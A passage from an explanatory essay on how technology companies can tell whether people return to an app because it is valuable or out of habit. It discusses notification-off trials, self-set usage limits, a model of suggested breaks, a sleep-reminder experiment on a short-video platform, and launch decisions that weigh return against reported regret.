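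People's choices after such a test are also informative. *Productive, Anxious, Lonely* (2016) studied people who went without push notifications for 24 hours. Afterwards, more than half reduced the number of notifications they received, and two said they would keep them off permanently. In an earlier study that turned off email alerts, every participant turned them back on. Apparently people find some prompts worth having and can tell which after a short time without them.

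The same approach works with a planned break or an easier exit. A few weeks away, as in the 2018 Facebook trial by Allcott and colleagues, gives a habit time to weaken, so people who return are more likely to have a reason other than habit. An assistant's developer could let users take their files and past conversations to a rival, then see how many stay.

Each of these tests removes only one cause of return. Turning off notifications doesn't stop someone from opening an app out of habit, and a student who can export their photos still has friends on the platform. Some services exist mainly to send notifications, such as reminders to take a pill, so a fall in return without them would not be a bad sign. People with the strongest cravings may also be the most willing to put up with friction, so a high rate of return after friction is added is better evidence of value for typical users than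 for the heaviest ones.

### Limits that users set in advance

A limit that people set for themselves shows what they wanted before they were tempted. If someone allows themselves 30 minutes of videos a day, a company could count visits within the limit as returns and any visit after it as a failure. Most people offered limits in the phone trial chose to use them.

Few people use the controls that platforms already offer, though. Cunningham and colleagues say that on most platforms at most a few percent of users adjust their ranking settings, although one platform raised participation as much as tenfold by making controls more visible. According to an internal Meta document that they cite, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. These figures can't both match what people would want if they thought about it.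 So the fact that someone hasn't set a limit isn't evidence that they are happy with unlimited use. A company would get better information by asking everyone to choose a limit when they join, with nothing selected in advance.

Telling people how much they use their phones is a gentler alternative, but the effect may not last. In *A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* (2025), notifications about app use cut participants' average phone time from 41.4 hours a week to 39.0. The next week, without the notifications, it rose to 42.4.

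### Breaks that the system suggests

Instead of waiting for people to set limits, a system could learn when to suggest a break. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, work out when this would benefit a company that wants engagement. They borrow equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. Foxes that eat too many rabbits eventually go hungry, and in the same way people who use a platform too much run out of interest in it:

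change in request rate = −αλ + βzλ(1 − p)

change in interest = γz(1 − z) − δzλ(1 − p)

Here λ is how often a person requests content, z is their interest on a scale from 0 to 1, and p is the share of requests that the system answers by suggesting a break. Usage fades at rate α, and good recommendations strengthen it at rate β. Interest recovers at rate γ, and content depletes it at rate δ.

Over time, the request rate settles at

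λ = γ ÷ (δ(1 − p)) × (1 − α ÷ (β(1 − p)))

This rate is highest when the share of requests answered with a break is 1 − 2α ÷ β, or zero if that number is negative. Suppose β is four times α. Without breaks, the person settles at 0.75 requests, in units of γ ÷ δ. The best policy answers half of all requests with a break, which raises the rate by a third, to 1. But only half of those requests bring any content, so consumption falls by a third, from 0.75 to 0.5.

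Saig and Rosenfeld tested a method that learns the best share of breaks for each person, using simulated users based on MovieLens ratings. Engagement was about 6% higher than with no suggested breaks. A simpler rule, which suggested breaks whenever use passed a threshold, did almost as well at the best threshold but did harm at a slightly lower one.

The researchers assume that long-term engagement is closely connected to wellbeing, and their system is designed to increase engagement. It will suggest a break only if the person is likely to use the platform more as a result, so it wouldn't help someone who would be better off coming back half as often.

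### The sleep reminder that kept people up

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to get people to stop watching for the night, but the campaign had the opposite effect (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*). Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For eight days, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users, ending the boost for each person once a reminder had appeared in their feed.

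The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with a control group of 100,000 others. About 18.5% of the group with the boost received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. During the campaign, the group with the boost used the app 14.75% more late at night and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks later, their late-night use was still 3.6% higher, but the difference in total use had disappeared.

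Luo and colleagues blame the recommender's own learning:

1. Before the campaign, the recommender underestimated some people's interest in celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it had little chance to discover its mistake.
2. The reminders put celebrities in front of these people, and their responses gave the recommender new evidence.
3. It began to recommend more celebrity videos, along with games, anime and other content popular with the same audience.
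4. When the campaign ended, the boost stopped but the new recommendations continued.

Several checks support this account. The campaign had no detectable effect on people who never opened the app during those hours, or on live streams, which the boosted ranking doesn't control. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign also gained more exposure.

But the changes to people's feeds look too small to explain so much extra use. During the campaign, celebrity videos rose from 2.03% to about 2.06% of recommendations, and games from 3.92% to 4.07%. Luo and colleagues think the recommender also got better at choosing videos within each category. They can't rule out that the celebrities made people fonder of the platform. The theory also predicts the largest effect among people who had been seeing a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit that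 pattern, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant.

The experiment measured time on the app but not return or whether people were glad they had stayed up. A system trained on return could go wrong in the same way, though, because whatever people do after a reminder becomes training data. A company could reduce this risk by showing reminders outside the feed and excluding people's responses to them from training. It should also keep measuring for months, since a test that ended with the campaign would have missed the lasting effect.

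### Deciding whether to launch a change

Suppose a company tests a change on a million users and compares them with a million who don't get it. Monthly return is 60.6% with the change and 60% without it. In a survey of people who returned, 70% in both groups say their visits were worth their time, but 22% of those with the change regret how much time they spent, compared with 20% of those without it. Whether the company keeps the change would depend on which safeguard it uses.

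| Safeguard | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Longer window | Launch if return is still higher after six months |
| Year-long holdout | Launch to most users, and withdraw the change if their regret stays higher than in the holdout |
| Return as a guardrail | Don't launch, because return hasn't fallen but the target, "worth your time", hasn't improved |
| Joint score: return × worthwhile | Launch, because the score rises from 42.0 to 42.4 |
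| Joint score: return × (worthwhile − regret) | Don't launch, because the score falls from 30.0 to 29.1 |
| Return after friction | Launch only if the gain survives with notifications off |
| Limits set in advance | Don't launch if most of the extra visits exceed people's own limits |

The change could pass under both the longer window and the simpler joint score because neither measures regret. A flat "worth your time" score isn't very reassuring, since people tend to say yes to that question. They can also think each visit was fine and still wish they had made fewer.

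The change raises the number of returning users who regret their time by 13,000, from about 120,000 to about 133,000, but only 6,000 more people return. Even if all 6,000 of them regret their time, the change must make things worse for thousands who would have returned anyway. The company should hold back the change until it knows which part of it people regret.
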